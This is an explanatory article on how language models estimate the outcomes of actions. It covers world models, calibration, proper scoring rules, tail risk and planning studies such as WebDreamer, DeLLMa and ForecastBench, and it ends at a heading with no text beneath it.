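# Asking language models to estimate the outcomes of actions: expected value, uncertainty and tail risk

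## What is a language model asked for when it estimates the outcome of an action?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, which lets it answer questions in ordinary language. People ask such models what will happen if they sign a lease, raise a price or skip a medical test. AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions, query the model in the same way before they send an email or delete a file. A full answer gives the likely result, how far the actual result may differ from it, and how bad the rare cases are. The vocabulary for judging such answers predates language models, and much of it comes from weather forecasting.

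### World models, and why text might supply one

Researchers call anything that predicts the result of an action a world model. It takes in an action and a state, which describes the current situation, and returns the possible results with a probability for each. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023) writes this as T(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. The term goes back to an early control system by Schmidhuber, which *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes as a controller with an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

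*LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example. Block A sits on block B, and block C is on the table. The action is to move A onto C. A language model that serves as a world model should reply that A is now on C, and that B and C are on the table. This action has only one possible outcome, so that outcome has probability 1. Most actions outside a toy world have several possible outcomes, and the outcome distribution lists them with their probabilities.

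An ordinary language model is trained to predict the next word from the words before it, not to estimate the outcomes of actions. But text that describes a situation and then an action often goes on to describe what happened next, so a model that predicts such text well has probably learned something about what leads to what. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes this argument. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that predicts the next observation from the history so far and the current action. The observation can be the contents of a web page, the state of a phone app or a sum of money.

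Learning the odds of events from text can be misleading, because people write about what is unusual and leave the ordinary unsaid. A flight that lands on time, for example, gets no article. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) calls this reporting bias and points out that how often an event appears in text is a poor guide to how often it happens. A model's written estimates can also be unreliable. The model has internal probabilities for its next word, but when it writes "about 2%", that figure is itself text. Nothing in next-word prediction forces the figure to match how often the event occurs in the continuations the model would generate, let alone how often it occurs in the world.

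### Three requests

The simplest request is for the probability of a named event: "If we ship this update tonight, what is the chance that the site goes down before morning?" The answer is one number between 0 and 1.

When the outcome is a quantity, such as a cost or a delay, one can ask the model for quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes falls, so 95% of outcomes fall below the 95th percentile. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) notes that the growth charts doctors use for children's heights are tables of quantiles. Two quantiles form a prediction interval. For example, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is a 90% interval, meant to contain the true figure nine times in ten.

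Researchers can also ask the model to simulate what happens after an action. In a typical prompt, which *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) prints in full, the researcher tells the model that it is a world model for a text environment, gives it the task, the history, the current observation and the action just taken, and asks it to reason about the action's effect and then write the next observation. Repeatedly feeding the prediction back in with a further action produces a rollout, which is one possible future simulated step by step. *From Word to World* (2025) treats a rollout as a multi-turn trajectory of text, which researchers can compare with the trajectory that the real environment produces. Some planning systems compare actions by their rollouts before taking any of them.

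The form of the request determines which questions the forecast can answer. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) works this out for models that forecast numerical time series, but the same reasoning applies to language models. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of an outage on Monday and a 10% chance on Tuesday. The chance of an outage on both days is 1% if the two are independent, 10% if one fault would cause both, and zero if the repair after a Monday outage rules out a Tuesday one. The daily figures are the same in all three cases, so they don't determine the chance of both outages. The paper proves more generally that forecasts for separate steps don't determine the probability of an event that depends on the whole path. With a collection of rollouts, one can estimate that probability by counting how many contain both outages.

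The drawback is that rare events need many rollouts. If an event happens in 1 of every 200 futures, and the model generates futures at exactly the right frequencies, there is a 61% chance that 100 rollouts will all miss it. It takes about 600 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### An invented example: the $5 million clause

Suppose an agent that handles a firm's contracts asks a language model about signing one. If the firm signs, there is a true 1-in-200 chance that a penalty clause takes effect and the firm loses $5 million. Otherwise, the firm gains $10,000.

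The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Here, in dollars, it is

0.995 × 10,000 − 0.005 × 5,000,000 = 9,950 − 25,000 = −15,050.

The $15,050 loss is an average over many contracts, not the result of any single one. In 200 such contracts, the firm can expect 199 gains, worth $1.99 million together, and one loss of $5 million. That is a net loss of $3.01 million, or $15,050 per contract, so a firm that wants to maximise expected value should not sign.

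If a model is asked for the typical outcome, it should give the median, the value in the middle of the distribution, which is a gain of $10,000. The 5th and 1st percentiles are also gains of $10,000, and a perfectly accurate 90% interval would run from $10,000 to $10,000. The loss appears only at the 0.5th percentile and below, which is lower than the percentiles most people think to ask for.

A handful of quantiles is also not enough to recover the average safely. The mean of a distribution equals the average of its quantiles over all levels, but Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that computing it from a coarse grid with unmodelled tails biases the result. In the invented case, the nine quantiles from 10% to 90% are all $10,000, so their average is also $10,000. Each quantile is correct, and the error in the average comes entirely from leaving out the tails.

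The median leaves out tail risk, which is the probability and size of the losses at the far end of the distribution. Financial risk managers often summarise tail risk by value-at-risk, a quantile of the loss over a set period. At the 99% level, this contract would show no loss, so even a measure designed for tails can miss a very large loss if its probability is low enough. Asking for the probability of a named event works better, because the answer to "What is the chance that the penalty clause takes effect?" is the figure that matters. But somebody must already have thought of the clause. The decision also depends on half a percentage point of probability, so a modest error in the estimate can reverse it.

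### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

Nobody can tell from one signing whether 1 in 200 was the right probability. Forecasts have to be judged over many cases, and they can be good in more than one way.

Three imaginary forecasters estimate the chance of failure for each of 100 actions, 10 of which will fail. The flat forecaster knows only the overall failure rate, so it gives every action a 10% chance of failing. The sorter recognises 20 of the actions as risky and gives each of them a 40% chance, and 8 of them fail. It gives each of the other 80 a 2.5% chance, and 2 of them fail. The alarmist picks out the same 20 actions but gives each of them an 80% chance, and gives each of the rest 30%.

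A forecaster is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the events it gives a 10% probability happen. The flat forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone choose among the 100 actions because it rates them all the same. Meteorologists call this kind of forecast climatological. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the example of forecasting Seattle's maximum temperature on the Fourth of July from the record of past Fourths of July, without considering the current weather.

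The flat forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If one failed and one successful action are drawn at random, the sorter gives the failed action a higher probability of failure 69% of the time and a lower one 3% of the time, with ties making up the rest. The alarmist does exactly as well, because discrimination depends only on the order of the probabilities. But its probabilities are badly calibrated, since it gives 80% where the failure rate is 40%. With a record of outcomes, poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. Replacing each 80% with 40% and each 30% with 2.5% makes the alarmist's forecasts identical to the sorter's, while no such substitution helps the flat forecaster.

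The basic check for intervals is coverage, the share of cases in which the true figure fell inside the interval. If a model gives 90% intervals for 50 project costs and 30 of the true costs fall inside, coverage is 60%, and the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place. Intervals that are too narrow, probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and predicted success rates above the true ones are all called overconfidence.

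A forecast can have good coverage and still be uninformative or omit a tail risk. A forecaster who answers "between minus a trillion and plus a trillion dollars" nine times out of ten, and gives a range that cannot contain the result the tenth time, has 90% coverage. In the contract example, an interval from $9,000 to $11,000 contains the result 99.5% of the time but gives no indication of the clause. Perez-Diaz and colleagues similarly note that a method can achieve exactly 95% coverage while the probabilities it gives to tail events are badly wrong.

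### Scores that reward candour

A score puts these qualities into one number. For a yes-or-no event the usual choice is the Brier score, which dates from 1950. If p is the stated probability, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then

Brier score = (p − y)².

Lower scores are better, and scores are averaged over many events. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) shows that the average equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty in the events themselves. The arithmetic for the three forecasters is as follows.

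| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Sorter | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.0675 |
| Alarmist | 0.0925 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The alarmist knows more than the flat forecaster but scores worse, so it is worth checking the parts of the score as well as the total.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best score, on average, by reporting what it believes. To see why, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p. By its own lights its average score will be

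q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The model can't change the last term. The term (p − q)² has its minimum, zero, when p equals q, so moving the report up or down from that point can only worsen the score.

Some plausible alternatives fail this test. If the score is the absolute distance |p − y| between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes a risk is 1 in 200 gets the best expected score by reporting zero, so the rule would reward concealing the risk posed by the penalty clause.

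The Brier score doesn't reward a forecaster for hiding a small probability, but the penalty is very small. A forecaster who believes 0.005 and reports 0 worsens its average score by 0.005², or 0.000025. In the contract example, reporting 0 moves the estimated expected value by $25,050. The logarithmic score, −log p for whatever outcome occurs, is also proper, but its penalty is infinite if the event happens after a forecast of zero. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is, so the choice of score has to fit the use.

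For a single quantile the standard score is the pinball loss. With τ for the level (0.95 for the 95th percentile), q now for the forecast quantile and z for the true figure, Fakoor and colleagues give it as

τ × |z − q| if z is at or above q, and (1 − τ) × |z − q| if z is below q.

Suppose a model puts the 95th percentile of a repair bill at $1,000. The penalty is 0.95 × 200 = 190 points if the true bill is $1,200, and 0.05 × 200 = 10 points if it is $800. Because underestimates are penalized more than overestimates of the same size, the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast is high enough that 95% of outcomes lie below it.

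The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, judges a whole distribution over a number. Write F(x) for the forecast probability that the result is x or less, and y for the actual result. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the result was x or less and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the question "will it be x or less?", added up over every possible x. It also equals twice the pinball loss added up over every quantile level. The score comes out in the units of the thing forecast, and for a forecast that names a single value it reduces to the distance between that value and the truth. One can compute it from samples too, so a set of rollouts that each end in a number can receive a CRPS directly.

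The contract shows that when losses are rare, such a score can take a long time to favour a truthful forecaster. Suppose one forecaster reports the true distribution, including the loss, and another reports a certain gain of $10,000. Lower scores are better. When the gain arrives, the truthful forecaster scores about $125 and the other scores zero. When the clause takes effect, the truthful forecaster scores about $4.96 million and the other about $5.01 million. The truthful forecaster has the better expected score, $24,925 against $25,050, but scores worse in 199 cases out of 200.

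A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only from forecasters that optimise the score. Developers can shape a model's forecasts by training it on the score. If a model only receives a question in a prompt, the score gives it no incentive to be candid and only measures how good its forecast is.

### Chance in the world and ignorance in the model

A stated probability mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Some of it is chance in the world, which would remain however much the forecaster knew. The rest is the forecaster's ignorance, which more information can remove.

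A small simulation in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) illustrates the difference between uncertainty due to chance and uncertainty due to ignorance. Each day the simulation draws a number μ, representing the current state of the atmosphere, from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws the day's outcome from a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1. A forecaster who sees μ states a variance of 1, all of it due to chance. A forecaster who does not see μ states a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, and the extra 1 is due to ignorance. Both forecasters' 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time, but the informed forecaster's are 3.3 units wide and the other's are 4.7. Gneiting and colleagues call the concentration of a forecast its sharpness, and recommend the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated.

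The 1-in-200 figure in the contract could be of either sort. In the first case, the clause is certainly there and takes effect in one contract out of 200, unpredictably. In the second, the model may not have been given the contract's last page, and it assigns equal probabilities to there being no such clause and to there being one with a 1-in-100 chance of taking effect. The overall probability is 0.5% and the expected value of signing is −$15,050 in both cases, but the best action differs. In the second case, someone can read the last page and sign only if the clause is missing, and that policy is worth $5,000 on average. If the same contract is signed 200 times, the chance of at least one loss is 63% in the first case and 43% in the second, although the expected number of losses is one in both.

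Much of a language model's ignorance comes from missing information that it could have been given. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) observes that the state of a realistic environment may be too large to fit faithfully into one prompt, so the text the model receives can omit the evidence that decides the result and include much that is irrelevant. An answer of "0.5%" alone doesn't show whether this has happened, so whoever asks for the probability also has to ask what further information would change it.

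## Does imagining each action's result lead to better choices?

If a language model can predict what an action leads to, an agent can try its options in text before committing to one. This is appealing when actions are hard to undo, such as submitting an order on a shopping site. Researchers have built two main kinds of system on this idea. One simulates the result of each action and scores it. The other lists the unknown facts that affect the results, gives them probabilities and computes each action's expected value. In their designers' tests, both did better than simply asking a model to act or choose, but accurate prediction may explain less of the improvement than the designs imply.

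### Simulate, score, act

An early system of the first kind was Reasoning via Planning (RAP), which Hao, Gu and colleagues introduced in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023). RAP uses one language model both as the agent, to judge which actions look sensible, and as the world model, to predict the state that follows each action. One of the tests was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks to reach a given goal.

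RAP explores sequences of moves with Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs. The search builds a tree in which each node is a predicted arrangement of blocks and each branch is a move. It follows promising branches to the edge of the tree, has the model predict what several further moves would do, and plays on from one of them until it reaches the goal or a depth limit. It then passes the rewards back along the path to update the estimated value of every move on it. In Blocksworld, a move earns reward if the model finds it probable and if the predicted arrangement meets more of the goal's conditions. At each node the search takes the move with the highest value of

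Q(s, a) + w √(ln N(s) / N(s′)),

where Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward of move a in state s, N(s) counts earlier visits to s, and N(s′) counts visits to the state that the move leads to. The second term is large for moves that the search has rarely tried, so the search doesn't settle on the first plausible plan. The weight w sets how much this matters.

With LLaMA-33B, a model from early 2023, RAP solved 64% of 201 problems, while the same model solved almost none when it wrote out a plan directly. RAP's success rate fell from 100% on problems that need two moves to 88% at four moves and 42% at six. Longer plans give prediction errors more chances to cause failure, but there are also many more sequences of moves to search. Doubling the number of search rounds from 10 to 20 raised success on six-move problems from 26% to 42%. RAP considered only moves that the rules of the puzzle allowed,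 so the model never had to judge whether a move was possible. A web agent doesn't have that help.

WebDreamer applies the idea to real websites. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. The model looks at the current page, proposes several actions and strikes out the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, the model writes a short description of how the page would change.
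3. The model rates each imagined result as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the system averages the ratings over several simulations.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest average, reads the real page that follows, and starts again.

The average roughly measures progress, but it isn't a useful expected value. A click that leads to a dead end and a click that places an unwanted order both rate 0, even though the unwanted order is far worse.

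WebDreamer, using the 2024 model GPT-4o, completed 37% of 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark on live websites. An agent that acted without simulating completed 26%. The 11-task difference has a standard error of about 6.5 tasks if the two runs are treated as independent, so this result alone is weak evidence. But the success rate also rose on two other benchmarks, from 17.6% to 23.6% and from 20.2% to 25.0%. Simulator quality also seemed to matter. When a small model not trained for this task wrote the predictions, the gain on Online-Mind2Web shrank to 5 points, and on the other two benchmarks the agent did slightly worse than with no simulation.

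To test whether the agent gained only from having the model compare its options before acting, Gu and colleagues removed the simulations and asked the model to rate the actions alone. This helped a little, but much less than the full system, and they concluded that simulation was crucial. However, removing the simulations also removed a paragraph of text about each action, which might help the model judge the action even if the prediction in it is wrong.

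### Forecast the unknowns, then compute

The second kind of system follows classical decision theory more closely. In *DeLLMa*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) had a model forecast the unknown facts before comparing any actions. In one test, a Californian farmer wants to know which fruit to plant for the highest revenue next year.

The model first lists factors that could affect revenue, such as the climate or the avocado yield, and a few possible values for each, such as "continued drought" or "mild improvement". A state consists of one value for each factor. The model rates how likely each value is with one of six phrases, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program turns the phrases into numbers and rescales them so that the probabilities for each factor add up to 1. It then samples states from these probabilities, treating the factors as independent.

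The system also needs utilities, which are numbers that express how good each result is for the user. It pairs every action with the sampled states and asks the model to rank small batches of pairs. The model might have to say, for example, whether planting avocados in a continued drought is better than planting apples after a mild improvement. A standard statistical method for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the rankings into a utility for each pair. Finally, the program computes the expected utility of each action a,

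EU(a) = Σ π(θ) U(θ, a),

where the sum runs over states θ, π(θ) is the forecast probability of the state and U(θ, a) is the utility of taking the action in it. In practice the program averages over the sampled states. It recommends the action with the highest result, and a user can inspect every number that went into it.

DeLLMa is more explicit about uncertainty than the other design, but its shortcuts handle rare losses poorly. Every value that the model calls "very unlikely" starts with the same weight, whether its true probability is 5% or 0.5%. Treating factors as independent understates the chance that several go wrong together, as when a drought cuts yields and raises water prices in the same year. A ranking also shows which result is worse, but not by how much. An outcome that loses every comparison, such as signing a contract and triggering its penalty clause, ranks last whether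 the penalty is $50,000 or $5 million.

Liu and colleagues checked the state forecasts separately by annotating the factors' true values by hand and comparing them with the stated probabilities. The average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 6.2 percentage points for GPT-4 (a version from November 2023), 6.4 for Gemini 1.5 and 14.2 for Claude 3, both from 2024. GPT-4's calibration is respectable, but a forecaster who gives every value the same probability can match it. On the logarithmic score, where lower is better, the three models scored between 1.09 and 1.20. Equal probabilities would score 1.10 with three values and 1.39 with four. DeLLMa typically used fewer than five values per factor, so although Liu and colleagues report that its forecasts beat randomised baselines, the margin may have been small.

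They also tried replacing the forecasts with equal probabilities for all values. On 120 fruit problems, the number of correct choices fell from 72 to 70 for GPT-4, from 57 to 55 for Gemini 1.5, and from 49 to 39 for Claude 3. The forecast probabilities therefore made almost no difference to accuracy for two of the three models. Most of the benefit must have come from elsewhere in the procedure, probably from making the model compare actions in specific circumstances.

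With more samples, DeLLMa chose correctly in 73% of the fruit problems and 64% of a set of stock-picking problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 reasoning model that received the question directly, was correct in 33% and 35%. But every fruit problem uses a subset of the same seven fruits in the same year, and every stock problem uses a subset of the same seven stocks in December 2023, so one lucky ranking can produce correct answers to many problems. The test also counts whichever option did best in hindsight as correct, even if another option had a higher expected value. By that standard, signing the contract with the 1-in-200 penalty clause would count as correct 199 times in 200.

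### Replacing the prediction with a placebo

If equal probabilities work nearly as well as the model's own, the content of a prediction may not matter at all. In November 2026, Chen and Chen tested this for lookahead planning in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, using the logic of a placebo-controlled drug trial.

Chen and Chen used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as putting a clean mug in a coffee machine. At each of 1,590 decision points, the agent had four candidate actions, one of which was impossible in the current state. A planning program with full knowledge of the game worked out which action was best. As in WebDreamer, a language model wrote a note predicting what would follow each action, then read the note and rated the action, here from 1 to 9. Chen and Chen changed only the notes.

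The experiment replaced the predictions with several kinds of text. Generic text of the same length tests whether more words help by themselves. Shuffled notes each describe the result of a different candidate action, so they are plausible but misplaced. The true next observation, supplied by the game, shows how much a perfect prediction would help. Flipped notes reverse the true outcome, so successful actions appear to fail and failed ones appear to succeed. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, and two newer open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model chose a best action; picking at random would score about 26%.

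| Note on each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Generic text, same length | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Model's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Own predictions, shuffled | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| True observation, flipped | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |
| True observations, shuffled | 56.2 | 74.5 | 74.2 |
| True observation | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

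True observations raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points and misleading notes lowered it by 5 to 12, so the notes clearly affected the models' choices. But the models' own predictions changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, no more than generic text did.

In one decision, a wrong prediction led Llama to rate a useless action above the correct one. The agent was at a garbage can and had just seen the CD it needed. It rated taking the CD, the correct action, at 7.34 and going to the garbage can, where it already was, at 6.82. Llama then predicted that it would arrive at the garbage can and find the CD, which raised the rating for going there to 7.47. The game would actually have replied "Nothing happens." When that reply replaced the prediction, the rating fell to 5.04.

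Llama often made this mistake, and its notes described 86% of the impossible actions as succeeding. The two larger models did so for only about a quarter, but their better predictions didn't improve their choices because they mostly flagged failures the models would have avoided anyway. Without any notes, Qwen chose an impossible action in only 3.7% of decisions. Its notes added little to what its ratings already reflected. They flagged the failure 84% of the time when Qwen already rated the impossible action lowest, but only 62% of the time otherwise.

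If that explanation is right, predictions from a model with more knowledge should help. Qwen's predictions raised Llama's accuracy by 5 points. They did not help Gemma, which had about as much knowledge as Qwen, and Llama's predictions lowered the accuracy of both larger models. This suggests that asking a second model to check a plan, or better still observing the real environment, helps more than asking the first model to write another paragraph.

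A prediction also can't supply information that the model has no access to. In 572 of the decisions, the best action was to look somewhere the agent had not yet seen, such as in a cupboard. True observations raised accuracy on these decisions by 18 to 21 points because they revealed what was there. The models' own predictions changed accuracy by between −3 and +2 points.

### Why wrong predictions can still help over a whole task

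As well as testing single decisions, Chen and Chen had the two larger models play 134 complete games, and here Qwen's own predictions did help. Its success rate rose from 81.3% when it rated bare actions to 90.3% when it rated them with its predictions, a gain of 12 games. This was slightly better than the 88.8% it achieved with true observations. But when the agent followed a prediction that the object it needed would be in a new place, the object was there only 32% of the time.

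Chen and Chen think the note restates what the model already believes at the moment the belief is useful. After many steps, the agent has a long history of places and objects it has seen. Given only an option such as "go to shelf 3", the model has to search that history to work out what the option implies. A prediction that shelf 3 holds only a vase puts the relevant memory next to the option. Consistent with this, Qwen revisited places less often with predictions (32% of its moves between places, down from 39%) and finished in 13.7 steps on average instead of 17.3.

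Results from notes without predictions support the same interpretation. Notes recalling what the agent last saw at each destination raised Qwen's success to 87.3%, two thirds of the full gain, and notes stating each action's purpose raised it to 86.6%. Shuffling the predictions among the actions cut success to 76.1%, below the result with no notes, so matching each note to the right action mattered.

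"Restatement" may somewhat understate the value of the predictions. Objects were in their predicted place 32% of the time, whereas without lookahead a first visit to a new place turned one up 16% of the time. Qwen's beliefs about where people keep watches and mugs were therefore informative, and such beliefs are a modest kind of world model. The remaining third of the gain, about 4 games out of 134, is too small to show whether prediction added anything beyond memory.

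Gemma succeeded 77.6% of the time when it took its first choice of action, with no rating or notes. The rating step lowered that to 70.9%, and adding Gemma's own predictions raised it only to 76.9%. These results show that a gain like WebDreamer's, from 26% to 37%, is not enough to establish that the predictions were accurate. But they come from one game with no element of chance, and from models much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so a stronger model's predictions might add more on the web.

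### Simulators written as code

A language model can also write a program that simulates the environment, which the planner then runs, instead of predicting each result in words. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, compared the two approaches in an artificial software project with a backlog, bugs and "debt" from rushed work. The rules were known; for instance, each step added one bug for every four full units of debt. An agent took 12 steps, and its score rose with the work it shipped and fell with bugs and debt.

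| How the agent chose its actions | Score |
|---|---|
| Lookahead with a simulator written as code | 7.5 |
| A simple fixed rule, no lookahead | 5.0 |
| Random actions | 3.8 |
| Lookahead with a language model predicting each state | 0.0 |

The code simulator did as well as planning with the true rules. Planning through the language model scored 0.0, worse than acting at random. However, when the program could not read the model's reply as a valid state, it assumed the action had changed nothing. Schwoebel and colleagues did not record how often this happened, so the score does not separate false predictions from badly formatted ones. An agent whose simulator reports "no change" for every action has no basis for choosing between them. The language model was also so slow that it looked only two steps ahead, while the code looked three, and the models tested were small ones from the Qwen2.5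 family that run on a laptop. The result shows the danger of planning with an unreliable simulator more than it measures what language models can do.

Across three such worlds, the programs exactly reproduced all 24 test runs of 20 steps, while the language model's step-by-step predictions reproduced none. With a program, the model's mistakes occur when it writes the code, which someone can read and test before use. The program then applies the same rules every time.

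This approach requires someone to know the rules. When Schwoebel and colleagues gave a small model example outcomes instead of the rules, the programs it wrote got only 43% of test cases right. Even when the model had the rules, accuracy fell from 100% with four interacting rules to 53% with eight and 15% with sixteen. Their checks test whether a program runs and respects certain constraints, such as a stock never falling below zero, but a program can pass them and still encode the wrong rule.

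A simulator written as code also has to be given the probabilities of chance events. In a simulated queue with a stated 30% chance of an arrival, the accepted programs reproduced the stated distribution to within 1.2 percentage points, but the 30% was an input. Similarly, a program could instantly calculate the consequences of the $5 million penalty clause over a thousand contracts if given the penalty's probability of 1 in 200, but it couldn't find that probability itself. Writing the simulator as code separates the mechanics, which a program can get exactly right, from the estimates, which still have to come from data or judgement, possibly a language model's.

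### How small errors compound

The language model failed all 24 runs partly because of simple arithmetic. If each predicted step has a probability ε of being wrong, and errors are independent, the probability that a rollout of t steps contains no error is

(1 − ε)^t.

A model that is right 95% of the time at each step gets through 20 steps without an error in 36% of rollouts. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%.

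Real errors are not independent, so Song and Cai (2026) treat the independent case as a reference point in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*. In their example, an agent predicts that a door has opened when it is still shut. The next prediction starts from an open door, so the agent plans to walk through it and then plans what to do in the next room. When errors cluster like this, more rollouts are free of errors than the formula implies, but the rollouts with errors are worse.

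*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tracked such an error by inserting a false fact into a text-based world model's description of the current state. The false fact persisted when the model fed each predicted state into the next prediction, but its effect faded in a version that reasoned through the intermediate steps without feeding predicted states back in. Models without this feedback were also more accurate over long horizons, even with the same training data.

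Probabilities compound as well as facts. Suppose that a website has a 0.5% chance of an outage each day, and a model generates futures in which the chance is 1%. For a single day the error is half a percentage point. Over 100 days, the true chance of at least one outage is 39%, but 63% of the model's rollouts contain one. No single day in those rollouts looks wrong, so a reader who checks them one step at a time will not find the problem. (Whether a set of rollouts captures rare outcomes at all is a separate matter.)

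The usual remedy for accumulating prediction errors is to replace predictions with observations as often as possible. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists this among several partial remedies, none of which removes the problem. WebDreamer takes one action and then reads the real page, so a bad prediction can spoil a choice but doesn't become the starting point for the next one. Gu and colleagues found that imagining a single step worked best. With two or three steps, the agent still beat one without simulation, but by less. The model tended to imagine convenient next actions, such as clicking a button that the predicted page did not contain, so every option looked fairly good. Observing more often doesn't help with an irreversible action, because the agent sees the real result only when it is too late to choose again.

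### Accurate predictions and good choices

A good choice depends on comparing the options correctly, and a world model can get that comparison wrong even if it has the lowest average prediction error.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two actions, A and B, whose true values are 80 and 100. Suppose that one model estimates them at 20 and 200. The estimates are off by 60 and 100, but the model picks B, which is correct. Another model estimates 95 and 90. It is off by only 15 and 10, and it picks A. In general,

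estimated gap = true gap + (error for B − error for A),

where each gap is B's value minus A's. Any error that affects both actions equally cancels out. A model that overstates every project's cost by $1 million will still rank the projects correctly. A much smaller error that affects only one of two close options can reverse the choice. (When there are many options, picking the highest estimate brings a bias of its own.)

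Average error also counts details that don't affect the decision. In *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), researchers added varying amounts of noise to the predictions of simulated planners in a grid world. Two of the resulting models had total errors within 1% of each other, but their success rates differed by 60 percentage points because one had noise in the variables that determined the right move. Noise in irrelevant variables could multiply the total error many times without affecting success. Noise in the agent's position was also harmless while it was small enough to leave the agent in the correct square, but success collapsed when the noise exceeded that level.

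Several studies of world models for mazes and simulated robots, none of which use language models, have found the same mismatch in practice. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of one model. Versions with lower one-step error planned better at short distances, but the two most accurate did worse than random actions at longer distances. *Rethinking Planning Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models* (2026) examined attempts to repair models that compression had damaged. The repaired model's choices got worse in 19 sets of candidate actions, and its prediction error had gone down in 16 of those. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) suggests that this may happen because tests of one-step accuracy consist mostly of situations that a planner never reaches. That study's measurements are imprecise because it used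 only three training runs and 50 planning attempts, and it found one case in which better prediction clearly improved planning.

Studies of language models have found something similar. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, in 31 text environments with tasks such as washing clothes and forging a key. Success depended mainly on whether the model got a few critical steps right, and the total number of steps predicted difficulty less well. In Chen and Chen's experiment, the critical detail was whether an action could be carried out. Models that predicted this correctly for more of the candidate actions were much more likely to choose well. How accurately they imagined the objects they would find made little difference for Llama and no detectable difference for the other two models.

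## How good are their probabilities for ordinary yes-or-no outcomes?

Many decisions depend on one yes-or-no event, such as whether a rival will cut its price before the end of the year. Most of the evidence on how well language models predict such events comes from forecasting tournaments, in which entrants state a probability and the organisers score it once the outcome is known. The events are mostly public news and don't depend on anything the forecaster does, so tournaments don't test whether a model can predict the effects of an action. On these questions, the best AI systems of 2026 are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. A single model that answers one prompt without help does much worse.

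### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the top system, from a company called Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. These comparisons did not detect a difference in accuracy, but they don't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

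Each round of ForecastBench has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. A program generates the dataset questions from templates and public data series. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots over the coming month than its recent average. The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and one was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents works as a forecast of 36%.

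Dataset questions suit language models because much of the work is looking up figures and finding how often something usually happens. On a preliminary leaderboard for these questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters. Market questions more often require judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on those too, which no other AI system that the institute had named had done before. The two types overlap, though. One market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which is also a matter of looking up data.

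The result came slightly earlier than projected. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, where lower is better, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Extending the trend, they projected parity for November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

### A human baseline from 2024

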